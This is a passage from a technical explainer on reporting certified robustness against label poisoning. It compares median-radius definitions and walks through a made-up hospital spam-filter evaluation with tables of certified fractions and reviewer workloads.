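Some papers also report the median radius, which they call median certified robustness, but they differ in which inputs they include. Levine and Feizi take the median over the whole test set, so misclassified inputs count against the defense. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* defines it over correctly classified inputs only, although its abstract refers to the median "over the test set".

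The choice of summary can reverse a comparison. The table compares Levine and Feizi's medians for CIFAR-10 with estimates for correctly classified images, interpolated between the budgets in Wang and colleagues' results.

| Base models | Median over all test images | Median over correctly classified images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 9 | about 14 |
| 250 | 5 | about 27 |

The smaller ensemble looks better by the first definition. The larger one looks better by the second because, although it gets only 56% of the images right, it tends to have large radii on those. As an extreme example, a classifier that always answers "cat" would have an unlimited median radius over the 10% of CIFAR-10 images it gets right, and no median radius over all images.

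A median over correctly classified inputs therefore needs to be reported with the accuracy. Neither median describes the inputs with small radii, which an attacker would target. Two systems could both have a median radius of 9 even if 5% of inputs have a radius of 0 in one system and 30% do in the other.

### A sample report

Suppose a hospital filters its email with 1,000 base models, trained on disjoint parts of the messages that staff have labelled as spam or legitimate. The hospital thinks an attacker could insert or delete at most 50 of these messages. The filter now always returns a label, but the hospital is considering sending a message to a human reviewer if its radius is below 50.

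The table below shows made-up results for a test on 10,000 messages. The last column uses the earlier result that a system with this rule is certain to keep answering only if the clean radius is at least twice the budget, here 100.

| Group | Messages | Wrong | Right, radius 0–49 | Right, radius 50–99 | Right, radius 100 or more | Certified fraction at 50 | Guaranteed correct answers with the rule |
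| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal mail | 4,000 | 200 | 300 | 700 | 2,800 | 87.5% | 70.0% |
| External business mail | 3,500 | 175 | 225 | 600 | 2,500 | 88.6% | 71.4% |
| Advertising | 2,000 | 160 | 240 | 500 | 1,100 | 80.0% | 55.0% |
| Phishing | 500 | 65 | 185 | 170 | 80 | 50.0% | 16.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 600 | 950 | 1,970 | 6,480 | 84.5% | 64.8% |

The report adds three further results:

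- **Worst-case accuracy at a budget of 50:** at least 86.0% on all messages and at least 59.0% on phishing.
- **Smallest protected radius:** 38, on a list of 20 automatic messages that the hospital always sends in exactly the same words. The next smallest is 71.
- **Assumptions:** altering a training message counts as two changes, the radii use only the votes, and the training data was clean when the hospital computed them.

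The overall certified fraction is 84.5%, and more than half of all messages have a radius of at least 100, but these figures hardly reflect phishing, which makes up only 5% of the test set. Half of the phishing messages are either already misclassified or lack a certificate at the budget the hospital is worried about. With 500 messages in the group, the sampling error is between four and five percentage points, far too small to explain the difference from the other groups.

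A worst-case accuracy of 59% on phishing means that one poisoned training set could change at most 140 of the 435 correct phishing predictions. That limit matters for an attacker planning a large campaign. For an attacker with a single phishing email to deliver, the relevant figure is 50%, and one who can choose among many emails will almost certainly find one without a certificate.

The protected list includes a problem that doesn't appear in any of the percentages. One automatic message, say an alert about a critical laboratory result, has a radius of 38, so the certificate doesn't rule out an attack that uses 39 poisons to send it to the spam folder. The hospital can fix this by delivering the alert through a verified sender list that bypasses the classifier. The proposed rule would be a poor fix, because it would send this alert to a reviewer every time, even without an attack. It could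 also delay the message with a radius of 71, because an attacker might need only 22 poisons to force a review.

For the rest of the mail, the rule would prevent an attacker with 50 poisons from causing any wrong label that the clean filter wouldn't have given. But it would take up reviewers' time. If the hospital receives 20,000 messages a day in the same proportions, reviewers would get at least 1,900 of them without an attack, and the hospital would have to plan for up to 7,040 during one. If it can't be sure that its training data is clean, it would need a radius of 150 for a guaranteed answer, and the maximum would rise above 7,040.

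Applying the rule only to outside mail would reduce the range to between 1,300 and 4,640 messages a day. Internal mail would keep its ordinary certificates, but 300 of the 4,000 internal test messages would still be classified correctly without being guaranteed at a budget of 50.
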